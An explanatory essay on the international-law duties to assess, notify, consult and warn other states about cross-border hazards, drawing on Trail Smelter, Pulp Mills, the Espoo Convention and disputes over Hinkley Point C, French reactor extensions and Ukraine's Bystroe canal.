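# Duties to notify and consult other states about cross-border hazards, and whether they could apply to AI

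## The duties to assess, notify, consult and warn in international law

International law sometimes obliges a government to tell other governments about a danger on its own territory. A dam, smelter or nuclear reactor can harm people across a border who had no part in the decision to build it. Over the past century, governments, arbitrators and judges have worked out what the source state owes to an affected state. The source state is the one on whose territory, or under whose control, the activity takes place, and an affected state is one that may suffer the harm.

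The source state has four duties, which apply at different times. Before approving a risky project, it must assess whether the project could cause significant harm abroad. If so, it must tell the affected state before giving approval (prior notification) and be ready to talk with that state in good faith about reducing the risk (consultation). Consultation does not give the affected state a veto. When an accident or other dangerous event has happened or is imminent, the source state must warn other states at once (emergency notification). The condition that brings a duty into force is its trigger, which is a forecast for the first three duties and an event for the fourth.

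Some treaties set out these duties, including the Espoo Convention of 1991 for planned projects and the Early Notification Convention of 1986 for nuclear accidents. Where no treaty applies, the duties rest on custom, which consists of rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and believe they must. The fullest attempt to write the custom down is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The United Nations General Assembly elects the Commission's jurists to codify and develop international law.

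An article in the International Law Commission's draft may restate existing law or propose something new, which affects its legal standing. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), by the project's special rapporteur, reports that the General Assembly "took note" of the draft. The Commission's official record, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no treaty based on the draft as of July 2015. The articles are therefore not binding in themselves. Each binds states only to the extent that it reflects customary law, and courts have confirmed some articles much more clearly than others.

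### The no-harm rule and due diligence

All four duties serve the older rule that a state must take reasonable care to keep activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. Lawyers call it the no-harm rule and usually trace it to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted south and damaged trees, soil and crops in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed in 1935 to put the dispute to three arbitrators, whose awards of 1938 and 1941 appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1941). The first award gave the United States $78,000 for harm done between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

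In the second award, the one lawyers still cite, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. A private company ran the smelter, but Canada was responsible for its conduct.

International law settled on due diligence, a standard of reasonable care by which a state's conduct is judged whether or not harm results. This is milder than a literal reading of the rule, which might make a state answerable for every serious injury that crosses its border. The International Court of Justice (2010), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, explained the standard in *Pulp Mills*, a case about two paper-pulp plants that Uruguay had approved on the river it shares with Argentina. A state must pass suitable rules,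 enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise both public and private operators.

The International Law Commission says that states must take the care expected of a "good Government", and more care when the hazard is greater. A rich state with a developed administration must do more than a poor one, though poverty does not fully excuse any state. Governments must keep up with changes in technology. They must also look for activities that carry a risk, rather than regulate only the dangers they already know about.

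A government also cannot excuse itself by saying that its own laws were weak. The Commission cites the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, in which the United States accused Britain of failing in its duties as a neutral. Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal leaned towards the broader American definition, and objected that the British one overlooked a neutral's obligation to amend inadequate laws. More recently, after a chemical accident at Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

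The Court returned to the standard in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion does not bind states, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on their existing obligations. The judges were unanimous, according to the American Society of International Law. They held that parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence when they take climate measures. Failing to regulate private companies adequately may itself be a breach, according to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025). The Court also treated cooperation as a separate duty, which states must perform continuously and in good faith.

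The opinion widens the range of states to which the duty is owed. Trail and *Pulp Mills* each involved one source and one neighbouring state. Greenhouse gases do not harm only one particular neighbour, and the Court held that states owe the international community as a whole the duty to prevent significant harm (Gilbert + Tobin, *A landmark climate verdict*). In principle, then, a state can complain of a breach without showing special injury to itself.

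### What counts as a risk

Most activities carry some risk, so the preventive duties apply only above a threshold. The International Law Commission defines this threshold by combining the probability of an accident with the magnitude of the harm it would cause. A high probability of significant harm meets it, as does a low probability of disastrous harm, but a very low probability of merely significant harm does not. A dam with a tiny chance of drowning a city downstream would therefore count, while a factory with an equally tiny chance of killing some fish would not. The Commission gave no formula or numbers. "Significant" means more than detectable but less than "serious" or "substantial", and whether the facts of a case meet that standard has to be decided case by case.

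The test is objective and depends on the danger that a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen, so an operator is not excused for underestimating the risk or failing to notice it. The result can change over time, so the duties may come to apply to an activity that was free of them when it began. For example, an earthquake may make a safe reservoir dangerous, or new scientific knowledge may expose a weakness in a structure that everyone had thought sound.

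The draft articles also cover only harm caused through the "physical consequences" of an activity, a limit the Commission added to exclude damage from monetary or social policy. The Commission gives the example of a weapons depot. The articles cover the risk that the depot explodes, because that risk comes from the physical properties of what is stored there, but not the risk that the owner uses the weapons in a war.

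### Assessment before approval

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment wherever a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The Court based this duty on the large number of states that already carried out such assessments. Before the ruling, a state could argue that it had to study effects abroad only if a treaty required it. The assessment must come before the project starts, and monitoring must continue afterwards for as long as needed.

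The Court was much less demanding about what goes into the study. Argentina wanted the Court to apply the Espoo Convention's detailed list of contents, but neither country had joined that treaty. The Court left each state to decide the content in light of the project's size and likely effects. The draft articles set only slightly stricter requirements. Under article 7, the company may do the study if the government accepts responsibility for the conclusions. The one fixed requirement is that the study evaluate possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states.

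Five years later came a pair of cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, which put the duties in order. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) extends the assessment duty from industrial plants to any activity that may do significant harm across a border, and it lays out a sequence:

1. The source state finds out whether there is a risk of significant harm abroad.
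2. If there is, it carries out a full environmental impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, it notifies the affected state and consults it in good faith, where that is necessary to settle on preventive measures.

A state that correctly finds no risk of significant cross-border harm at the first step has no further duties. When Nicaragua dredged the San Juan River, Costa Rica feared that the work would reduce the flow of its own Colorado River and damage a wetland. A 2006 Nicaraguan study had predicted no significant effect on that flow, and experts for both countries later agreed. The International Court of Justice (2015) found no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to make a full assessment and therefore no duty to notify or consult Costa Rica. The Court also found that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess the effects of a road it built along the same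 river, but had not broken any substantive environmental obligation.

A weakness of this sequence is that the government that wants the project also makes the first judgement about whether other states need to be told. A court can correct that judgement only if the case reaches it, and then only years later.

### Notification before approval

*Pulp Mills* remains the most detailed ruling on what proper notification involves, although much of the detail came from a treaty, the 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay. Under the statute, a country planning works on the river first had to inform a joint river commission, which had 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause the other country significant damage. If it might, or if the commission could not decide, the planning country had to formally notify the other. The other country then had 180 days to respond and, if it objected, the two had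 another 180 days to negotiate.

Uruguay took these steps late or not at all. It granted the first mill its initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the assessment some weeks later. It granted the second mill the same authorisation on 14 February 2005, and Argentina received the file between August 2005 and January 2006. The Court held that a state must notify its neighbour before deciding whether a plan is environmentally acceptable, while the neighbour can still help complete the assessment.

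The International Court of Justice rejected several defences that Uruguay offered. The companies had told the river commission about their plans, but the court ruled that the duty to inform lies on the state and that information from private sources does not fulfil it. Uruguay had followed its own environmental decree, but domestic law does not excuse a breach of a treaty. In March 2004 the two foreign ministers had also reached an understanding on a different way of sharing information. This could perhaps have replaced the treaty procedure for the first mill if Uruguay had sent the information it promised, but it never did.

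Outside treaties the duty is more limited, though its existence is no longer in much doubt. In the 2015 case both countries accepted that general international law requires notification and consultation when there is a risk of significant harm. The Court applied the same threshold in 2022 in a dispute over the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. Chile complained that Bolivia had not notified it of various works near the river. The Court rejected the claim because customary law requires notification only of planned activities that pose a risk of significant harm.

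Article 8 of the draft specifies duties that customary law leaves vague. The source state must send the affected state its assessment and the technical information behind it, including analysis as well as raw data. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to approve the activity. If it discovers only after approval that another state is at risk, it must notify that state as soon as it reasonably can. The six-month wait seems to be a proposal rather than a rule of customary law, because the standstill that the Court enforced against Uruguay followed the timetable in the 1975 statute.

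Article 14 allows a source state to withhold information vital to its national security, as well as industrial secrets and intellectual property, but it must still provide as much information as it can. The International Law Commission suggests that this could include a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. Under article 11, a state that has not been notified may ask the source state to reconsider if it has reasonable, documented grounds for concern. The source state must then either notify it or explain in writing why notification is not required. If the explanation does not satisfy the state that asked, the two states must consult. This partly addresses failures to notify, but it helps only a state that already suspects a risk.

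### Consultation without a veto

The classic authority on consultation is the 1957 Lac Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain. France wanted to generate electricity by diverting water from Lac Lanoux, a lake in the Pyrenees that drained towards Spain, and planned to return an equal volume before the river reached the border. Spain argued that the scheme needed its agreement. The tribunal disagreed, but said that consultations must be genuine and "must not be mere formalities". It also observed that an affected state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith.

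Article 9 of the draft tries to balance the interests of the two states. Either state can call for consultations, and the two must agree at the outset on a reasonable time frame. They are to weigh, among other things, the degree of risk, the value of the project to the source state, the cost of prevention and the possibility of doing the work elsewhere. If they fail to agree, the source state may go ahead, but it must still take the other state's interests into account. The Commission reasoned that requiring agreement would in effect give the other state a veto.

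*Pulp Mills* shows that the duty to consult mostly gives the affected state time. While the talks lasted, Uruguay could not build the mills or authorise anyone else to. Uruguay argued that laying foundations was only preparatory work, but the Court rejected the distinction. The restriction ended when the talks failed on 3 February 2006, and Uruguay could then build at its own risk. Argentina contended that construction had to wait for the Court's judgment. The Court disagreed, noting that the treaty gave it power to settle disputes about the rules but not to authorise construction.

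### Warning in an emergency

The duty to warn comes from a different source, the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines, and that this knowledge was enough to oblige it to warn approaching ships, even without a finding that Albania had laid them. The Court based the duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. The duty applied even though no one had proposed a project or applied for approval.

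Article 17 of the draft turns this into a general rule for hazardous activities. The source state must notify the states likely to be affected of an emergency "without delay" and by the fastest means it has. The International Law Commission interprets "without delay" as immediately upon learning of the emergency. The duty also covers emergencies that are forecast as imminent but have not yet happened, and the cause may be natural or human. Article 16 adds preparation through contingency plans, early warning systems and national points of contact, which are the offices that send and receive emergency notifications.

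Prior notification is slow by design, since the source state waits while the affected state receives a file, studies it and replies. An emergency warning is a single message with no reply period or pause for negotiation, and its value depends on arriving early. Secrecy also seems to be a weaker reason for withholding an emergency warning. The Commission describes the exception for security and industrial secrets as a limit on three duties to provide information (before approval, during operation and to the public) and does not mention emergency warnings among them.

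### Breach without harm

A state can breach these duties even if no harm results. The breach is complete when the government approves the project without having notified its neighbour, because the neighbour then loses its chance to ask for changes before the plans are final. The International Court of Justice accepted that the procedural and substantive duties in the 1975 statute serve the same end, but held that states must answer for them separately, so complying with one kind does not excuse breaching the other.

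The Court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. It found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its substantive ones, because there was no conclusive evidence that the mill operating since November 2007 had harmed the river or that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence. (The other mill was never built at the site.) Argentina had argued that a precautionary approach should put the burden on Uruguay to prove the plant harmless. The Court kept the burden of proof on whichever side asserted a fact, which makes harm much harder to establish than a missed notification.

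Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to order the mill dismantled, to award compensation for losses in tourism and agriculture, and to require guarantees that Uruguay would respect the procedure in future. It received only a declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongfully, which the Court considered sufficient satisfaction. The judges reasoned that Uruguay had been free to build once the negotiations failed, so dismantling the mill would be out of proportion to a procedural breach. They refused the guarantees because a state's good faith must be presumed. In July 2006 the Court had also declined to halt construction while the case was pending, according to its overview of the case, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*.

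After this judgment, a government set on building could reasonably expect few consequences for skipping notification, but some risk remains. The Court did not rule out stronger remedies for procedural breaches in general. It let the mill stand partly because the plant had turned out not to breach any substantive duty, which Uruguay could not have known for certain when construction began. The Court also held that both countries must keep cooperating through the river commission and that Uruguay must keep monitoring the plant.

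## The Espoo Convention and the dispute over Hinkley Point C

In *Pulp Mills* the judges left each state to decide what a cross-border assessment should contain, but states that have joined the Espoo Convention have much less freedom. The treaty, formally the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context, opened for signature in Espoo, Finland, in February 1991 and entered into force in September 1997. Its secretariat is part of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also includes the United States, Canada and the states of Central Asia.

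Under the treaty, a source state must notify other states only if harm abroad is "likely". Governments have disagreed for more than a decade about whether that word covers a disastrous but very improbable nuclear accident. The best-known dispute concerns Hinkley Point C, a British nuclear power station.

### What the treaty requires

Under the amended text in UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), a source state must give notice of a project if it is of a kind listed in Appendix I and is likely to cause a "significant adverse transboundary impact". The impact must arise in one party's territory from an activity in another's, and it must not be exclusively global, so a coal plant's contribution to climate change would not be enough. The same rules apply to a major change to an existing activity.

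The original Appendix I had seventeen entries, including oil refineries, large dams, motorways, major mines and the felling of large areas of forest. The appendix covers nuclear power stations of every size. With a list, governments don't have to argue about which industries are hazardous, but the list can have gaps. When the United Kingdom signed, it objected that the list included offshore oil and gas production but not onshore. According to the University of Bergen's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, a 2004 amendment revised the list and let affected states help decide what an assessment should cover.

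If a project is not on the list, any state concerned can ask for talks on whether to treat it as if it were listed. The source state must take part, even if it thinks the project is harmless.

For a project that meets both conditions, the procedure has six steps:

1. The source state notifies every party that it thinks may be affected, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public. It describes the project, any known effects abroad and the decision it has to make, and sets a reasonable deadline for a reply.
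2. The affected state replies by the deadline and says whether it wants to take part. If it declines or does not answer, the remaining steps do not apply to it.
3. The source state supplies the assessment documents. They must cover, among other things, reasonable alternatives (including not building at all), the methods and assumptions behind the predictions, and the gaps in knowledge. They must also include a summary for non-specialists.
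4. People in the parts of the affected state that the project may harm can read the documents and comment. Their opportunity must be equivalent to the one that the source state gives its own public.
5. The two governments consult about the possible impact and ways to reduce it, within a time frame that they agree at the start.
6. The source state makes its decision, taking "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the consultation, and sends the affected state the decision with its reasons.

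The affected state has no veto at any step, just as Spain had none in the Lac Lanoux arbitration. Small omissions can still leave a procedure incomplete for years. Montenegro complained that Bosnia and Herzegovina had not given it a time frame for commenting on a dam on the Drina River. In August 2023 Austria told Ukraine that it considered their consultations over two old reactors unfinished because it had not received Ukraine's final decision. UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023) covers both disputes as part of the committee's work reviewing compliance with the treaty.

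A state that has not been notified but thinks a listed project will harm it can ask the source state for information and discussions. If the two states cannot agree whether significant harm is likely, either may put that question to an inquiry commission without the other's consent. Each state appoints one expert, and those two choose a third as president. The commission normally has two months to give its opinion, which is advisory. The first such commission dealt with a Ukrainian canal in the Danube delta.

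### Secrets and security

Article 2(8) preserves each state's right to apply national laws protecting information whose release would harm industrial and commercial secrecy or national security. On its face, it lets a government remove sensitive pages from the documents, but some governments have interpreted it much more broadly.

In April 2023 Belarus complained about a barrier that Poland had built through the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage Site on their shared border. According to UNECE, Poland replied that the treaty did not apply to the barrier, and that article 2(8) allowed it by letting national law take precedence for reasons of national security. The Committee asked Poland to specify its security reasons in detail. It also asked both countries what they meant by "deforestation" and "large area", because the treaty's list of activities includes the deforestation of large areas.

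The European Union has since taken Poland's side. The Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026), a collection of statements from a meeting that June, includes one on the Committee's findings about Poland. In it, the EU supports Polish border defences and asserts that article 2(8) covers "such projects". That reading is hard to reconcile with the clause's wording, which concerns the supply of information and does not exempt whole projects. If this reading prevailed, a government could avoid notification entirely by declaring a project a matter of security.

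### Membership and use

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* lists 44 states and the European Union as parties. Russia, the United States and Iceland signed the treaty in 1991 but never ratified it, so its procedures do not bind them.

Canada did ratify the convention, but with a reservation that excludes projects outside the federal government's powers over environmental assessment. Eight European states objected. Ireland said the reservation appeared to exclude projects under provincial control, and France added that a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse failing to perform a treaty. Canada replied that the negotiators had deliberately dropped a ban on reservations, and that it would accept treaty relations only with the reservation in place.

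States outside the UNECE region, such as China, cannot yet join the Espoo Convention. In 2001 the parties agreed to open it to every member of the United Nations, but the change cannot take effect until enough parties ratify it. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union recorded a call for the United Kingdom and Armenia to ratify it before the parties' next meeting, which the United Nations' *Meetings of the Parties to the Espoo Convention and its Protocol* lists for 1–4 December in Geneva.

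Governments in the region use the treaty routinely. In the official review of practice from 2003 to 2005, UNECE (2008) named 24 parties that had listed cross-border procedures, including the United Kingdom. By December 2020, parties had applied the treaty more than 1,000 times, according to IISD, a policy institute that reports on environmental negotiations. That averages a little over 40 times a year since 1997. The total excludes projects that a government should have notified other states about but did not, which usually come to light only when somebody complains.

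### The Implementation Committee

Complaints go to the Implementation Committee, whose members the parties nominate. Eight members attended its session in August and September 2023. A member stays away when the Committee discusses the country that nominated them.

A party can start a case by making a submission about another party or about its own difficulties in complying. The Committee can also open a case on its own initiative if the information it has gathered creates a "profound suspicion of non-compliance". Members of the public and campaign groups cannot bring a case themselves, but they can send the Committee information that leads it to open one.

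Most cases seem to be started by someone other than a government. By the autumn of 2023, according to UNECE, the Committee had numbered its files under the treaty up to 9 for submissions by states, 11 for its own initiatives and 37 for information gathering. All three information files it opened at its session that autumn came from campaign groups. States may be reluctant to formally accuse a neighbour when they have other business with it or expect to build something near a border themselves.

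The Committee can find that a state has broken the treaty and recommend remedies, such as amending a law, notifying a neighbour or holding back work on a site. Its findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, which all the member governments attend and which is normally held every three years. Neither body can fine a state or stop a project. The Committee works largely by letter, and some governments do not reply. It wrote to Kyrgyzstan again after the country had ignored "numerous reminders" about a definition in its environmental law.

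States could in principle take their disputes to court instead. The treaty lets a party accept compulsory settlement by the International Court of Justice or by arbitration in disputes with other parties that have done the same. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, only Austria, Bulgaria, Liechtenstein and the Netherlands have done so.

### Hinkley Point C

Hinkley Point C is a two-reactor power station on the coast of Somerset, in south-west England. It is 150 miles from the Irish coast, according to Energy Voice, a trade news site. The British government granted planning consent in March 2013. Nuclear plants are on the Appendix I list, but the government had not notified any other party because it did not think significant harm abroad was likely.

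The government argued that British safety regulation made a severe accident so improbable that it was not a likely effect of the project. An Taisce, an Irish heritage and conservation charity, challenged the consent in the English courts on this point and lost.

Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, took the complaint to the Implementation Committee, according to Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016). The Committee decided there was a profound suspicion of non-compliance. Energy Voice reports that the Committee wrote to the UK government about its failure to notify countries that fallout could reach, however unlikely an accident might be. In 2016 the Committee found that the UK had broken the treaty.

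British ministers did not accept the finding. In May 2016 the Labour MP Paul Flynn asked what it meant for government policy. The energy minister, Andrea Leadsom, replied that the government was confident it had met its international obligations, and that the recommendations still needed approval from the Meeting of the Parties in June 2017 (*2016 Parliamentary Question to the Department for Energy and Climate Change*).

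Before that meeting the Committee went further and said that the United Kingdom should consider refraining from more work on the site, according to the Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*. EDF, the French company building the plant, answered that the Supreme Court had already rejected An Taisce's case, but that ruling settled the question only in English law, not under the treaty.

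The parties met in Minsk in June 2017 and did not endorse the finding. Seman (2017), an energy campaigner writing the following week, called it unprecedented for the parties to end a meeting without endorsing any decision, and blamed politics and the nuclear lobby. The failure was not specific to Hinkley, because the recommendations on the plant were part of a single draft decision on compliance that also dealt with other matters, and the whole draft failed.

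A month later the British government offered some of what the Committee had wanted. In a letter to Germany, the UK government (2017) maintained that it had not broken the treaty and noted that the parties had not endorsed the recommendations. But it recognised "the value of constructive engagement" and invited Germany to comment on the plant's possible cross-border effects. In August the Dutch nuclear regulator posted a similar set of links under the title *Hinkley Point C Espoo grensoverschrijdende inspraak* (2017), or "Hinkley Point C Espoo cross-border public participation". The annex describes the material as being for further dialogue with the states that had asked for it.

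These states therefore received documents and a chance to comment more than four years after the planning consent, when work on the site was already under way. Comments at that stage could still improve monitoring or emergency planning, but they could hardly affect whether the plant was built, where it stood or what kind of reactor it used.

The government also lost under a second treaty, the Aarhus Convention of 1998, which gives the public the right to obtain environmental information and take part in decisions. In 2017 the convention's compliance committee criticised the United Kingdom's handling of Hinkley. According to the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, the committee held that authorities must consider how large the effects of a nuclear accident would be, even when the risk is very small. The government repeated that Hinkley would have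 "no significant adverse effect on the environment of any other country".

British practice was more careful at first at the next plant, Sizewell C, a pair of similar reactors on the Suffolk coast. The Planning Inspectorate (2021) recorded three rounds of checks for effects abroad. In the first, officials identified the Netherlands as a state to notify. In the second and third, which considered later versions of the application, they identified none, as World Nuclear News reported in *UK sees no transboundary issues with Sizewell C*. The main change from Hinkley was that officials identified a state to notify at an early stage, while the plans could still change. The government's view of the risk seems to have changed little.

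### Whether an improbable disaster is a likely impact

The ordinary meaning of "likely" supports the British reading. The treaty sets two conditions, and a nuclear plant's place on the list satisfies only the first. If any conceivable accident satisfied the second, every nuclear plant near another country would meet it, and the word "likely" would have no effect for nuclear plants.

Simple arithmetic also supports this reading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a modern reactor has a one in a million chance of a large radioactive release in any year. Two such reactors running for 60 years would then have a chance of about 1 in 8,000 of a release, which few people would call likely. There is also a practical worry. Fallout can travel a long way, so a government that must notify based on the worst case has no obvious point at which to stop, and might have to send documents to most of Europe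 for each reactor.

The Implementation Committee instead holds the source state to the test that "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded." UNECE published that wording with the decisions of the parties' 2008 meeting, and the Committee applied the test again in 2023. The Committee justifies it by the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about serious harm is not a reason to delay protective steps.

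The test is easy to meet, even outside the nuclear industry. A developer planned a large tourist complex in Ukraine's Svydovets mountains, 78 kilometres from the closest border. The Committee conceded that effects abroad were "not a priori self-evident", but still thought significant harm possible because the project was large and the Tisza River connected the site to the neighbouring countries. It closed the case only because the project had not gone ahead. Unlike in *Pulp Mills*, the burden falls on the source state, which must notify its neighbours unless it can exclude significant harm.

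The British argument about the text also has an answer. A nuclear plant in normal operation seldom threatens serious harm in another country, so the most obvious reason to list nuclear plants is that they might have an accident. If improbable accidents never count, listing the plants has little effect.

Customary law supports the same conclusion, since the International Law Commission's threshold includes a low probability of disaster. But the Commission set that threshold ten years after governments signed the Espoo Convention, whose drafters chose "likely" rather than "risk". The British government could therefore fairly reply that a state is bound by the words it agreed to.

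On notification alone, the Committee has the better argument. Notifying a neighbour takes little effort and doesn't stop the project, and the neighbour can use the information to plan for an emergency even if it has no objection to the plant. A mistaken decision to stay silent could do great harm. The case for the Committee's reading weakens with distance, because its test sets no distance beyond which a government can rule out harm. A rule that always required notification of states within a fixed radius of a nuclear plant would be clearer than either reading of "likely".

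### Extending the lives of old reactors

The same question arises whenever a government extends an old reactor's operation beyond its design life. Unlike a new plant, an extension may need no construction, and the government can argue that it has made no decision for its neighbours to discuss. After Ukraine extended the lives of two reactors at Rivne, the Meeting of the Parties adopted a decision on whether it had complied with the treaty. In 2023 the Committee welcomed Ukraine's steps but regretted that it had not met all the requirements. The Committee was also following extensions at 12 reactors across four Ukrainian plants. Most of the states that had replied to its questions about two of those plants were still waiting for final decisions.

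In December 2020 the parties adopted guidance on when the treaty applies to extensions of a reactor's lifetime, and the UNECE report shows how the Committee uses it. The guidance applies whether or not national law gives a reactor a formal lifetime. It gives a non-exhaustive list of typical situations in which continued operation amounts to an extension. For example, a regular safety review does not normally indicate an extension, but it may when it comes near the end of the reactor's expected lifetime and supports a decision to keep it running.

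The Committee applied the guidance to Borssele, a Dutch reactor near the Belgian border. It concluded that a series of legal changes between 2010 and 2013 had extended the reactor's life and set a closing date at the end of 2033. The Dutch authorities had notified the neighbouring Belgian region of Flanders but not the national authorities in Belgium or Germany. The Committee nonetheless found no profound suspicion of a breach. Germany had learned of the proceedings at a meeting of a joint Dutch-German body in September 2012, and did not think it had grounds to demand discussions. The Netherlands has consulted ten potentially affected parties about a further extension beyond 2033, which suggests that at least one government now finds it easier to notify widely than to argue about how likely cross-border harm is.

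France has resisted. While gathering information on 32 French reactors at eight plants, the Committee examined one of them in 2023, the first unit at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley. French law has no concept of a design life or a lifetime extension, and reactors can keep running as long as they pass a safety review every ten years. The Committee looked at the facts rather than the legal form. The fourth review came at the end of the reactor's fortieth year, and the French regulator had written that designers had assumed a service life of 40 years. The regulator had also authorised "noticeable" changes to the plant, and the operator put the average cost of the work at €235 million per reactor.

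France replied that the modifications had no cross-border impact. It did not mention a letter of 14 January 2021 in which Italy had described itself as an affected party and asked to take part in a cross-border procedure. The Committee found no sign that France had answered Italy, although the treaty requires a source state to exchange information with any party that makes such a request about a listed project.

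The two sides appear to be measuring the impact from different starting points. The French regulator expected the work to make a meltdown less likely and to limit the consequences if one happened. France has a reasonable case if the comparison is with the same reactor a year earlier, because the danger to Italy went down. But compared with closing the reactor after 40 years, letting it run adds ten or more years in which Italy faces the risk of an operating accident. The second comparison fits the decision better, because the regulator was deciding whether the reactor could continue and on what conditions.

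The Committee used the 2020 guidance to decide whether the treaty covered the extension. To judge whether harm abroad was likely, it relied on its earlier findings about reactor extensions, which it had reminded France of in February 2022. It found a profound suspicion that France had broken its duties to assess, to notify and to answer Italy. It then opened a case on its own initiative and invited France to a hearing in June 2024. The case covers a single reactor, but much the same question arises for the other 31 in the file.

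## The Danube canal and the Ostrovets nuclear plant

The disputes over British and French reactors were about whether a government had to notify its neighbours at all. In two other cases under the Espoo Convention, the neighbour knew about the project and objected, but the source state built it anyway. Ukraine dug a shipping canal through the Danube delta despite Romania's protests, and Belarus built a nuclear power station at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. The parties to the treaty found both countries in breach, but neither finding stopped the project.

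### The Bystroe canal

The Danube delta covers about 5,800 square kilometres, 86 per cent of it in Romania and the rest in Ukraine and Moldova. It has been on the World Heritage List since 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, silt and poor maintenance closed Ukraine's own channels to large ships, according to *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*, a book chapter on two Danube disputes. That left two routes to the Black Sea, both through Romania. Ukraine wanted to reopen the Bystroe arm of the river so that ships could avoid the Romanian routes.

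Romania learned of the plan in 2002. Ukraine sent Romania a diplomatic note that December but did not follow the treaty's procedure in detail, because it thought significant harm there unlikely, according to UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008). A Ukrainian campaign group complained to the treaty's secretariat in 2003, before the digging started, but the Implementation Committee then had no mandate to act on such information.

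Ukraine approved the first phase in April 2004 and started work in May. Romania complained formally on 26 May. Ukraine handed over its environmental assessment on 5 August, when work had been under way for at least two months.

### The inquiry commission

On 19 August 2004 Romania asked for an inquiry commission. This put its complaint on hold, because the Committee may not consider a matter while a commission is examining it. The conservation group WWF dates the commission's creation to June 2005, after negotiations between the two governments. The Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom helped to find candidates for the chair, according to UNECE's *Report of the Working Group on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2007), and the post went to Professor Joost Terwindt. Also in June 2005, Ukraine's environment minister announced that construction would stop until the spawning season ended.

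The commission had to decide whether the canal was likely to cause significant harm in Romania. With help from specialists, it examined physical changes to the water and sediment, and the effects on wildlife. Terwindt later stressed to governments that assessing physical changes and assessing effects on wildlife are different kinds of evaluation, and said expert judgement can produce an acceptable estimate of the impact.

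On 10 July 2006 the commission concluded unanimously that significant cross-border harm was likely. A US embassy cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, summarised the main effects. The work would destroy floodplain habitat where fish spawn and birds nest, expose fish downstream to more suspended sediment, and cloud the Black Sea where dredgers dumped spoil. The commission thought the second phase could do even more harm in some respects. Ukraine had chosen one of the three experts, so it could not easily dismiss the opinion as Romania's view.

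The treaty describes the commission's role as advisory, but the Implementation Committee later held that neither state could challenge the commission's opinion. It also held that if the commission found that harm was likely, the source state should notify its neighbour immediately.

The main weakness was delay. A commission normally has two months to answer, but Romania waited almost two years after requesting one, and by then Ukraine had largely completed the first phase of the canal. In May 2007 governments discussed using the treaty's trust fund to start a commission's work before the two states had paid for it.

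### The caution to Ukraine

Ukraine did not notify Romania after the commission reported. Between July and December 2006, Romania sent five notes asking to take part in the assessment. In October, the Ukrainian authorities approved the second phase based on documents stating that it would cause no significant cross-border harm. On 4 November, a dredger returned to clear stretches that had silted up since 2004, according to *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) by the International Commission for the Protection of the Danube River (ICPDR).

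Romania complained again in January 2007. Ukraine's formal notification arrived on 24 April, more than nine months after the commission's opinion, and the canal officially opened on 2 May. In June Ukraine gave Romania two weeks' notice of an event in the delta town of Vilkove. Ukraine counted the event as consultation between governments, while Romania understood it as a public hearing.

The Implementation Committee sent both countries draft findings in November 2007. Under the draft, Ukraine could still comply on the second phase by completing the treaty's steps before it took a final decision. Ukraine took that decision on 28 December without completing them. The Committee did not know this when it finalised its text in January, and had to revise it after the secretariat learned of the decision in February.

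The Committee's findings on the first phase were surprisingly lenient. It did not treat Ukraine's approval in 2004 as a clear breach, because Ukraine had assumed that significant harm was unlikely and the commission's later opinion did not apply retroactively. This reasoning gives a government some incentive to judge its own project harmless and build quickly. The Committee tried to limit this incentive by saying that Ukraine should have suspended work as soon as Romania asked for an inquiry. But it conceded that the treaty did not clearly require this, and inferred the obligation from the treaty's purpose of preventing harm.

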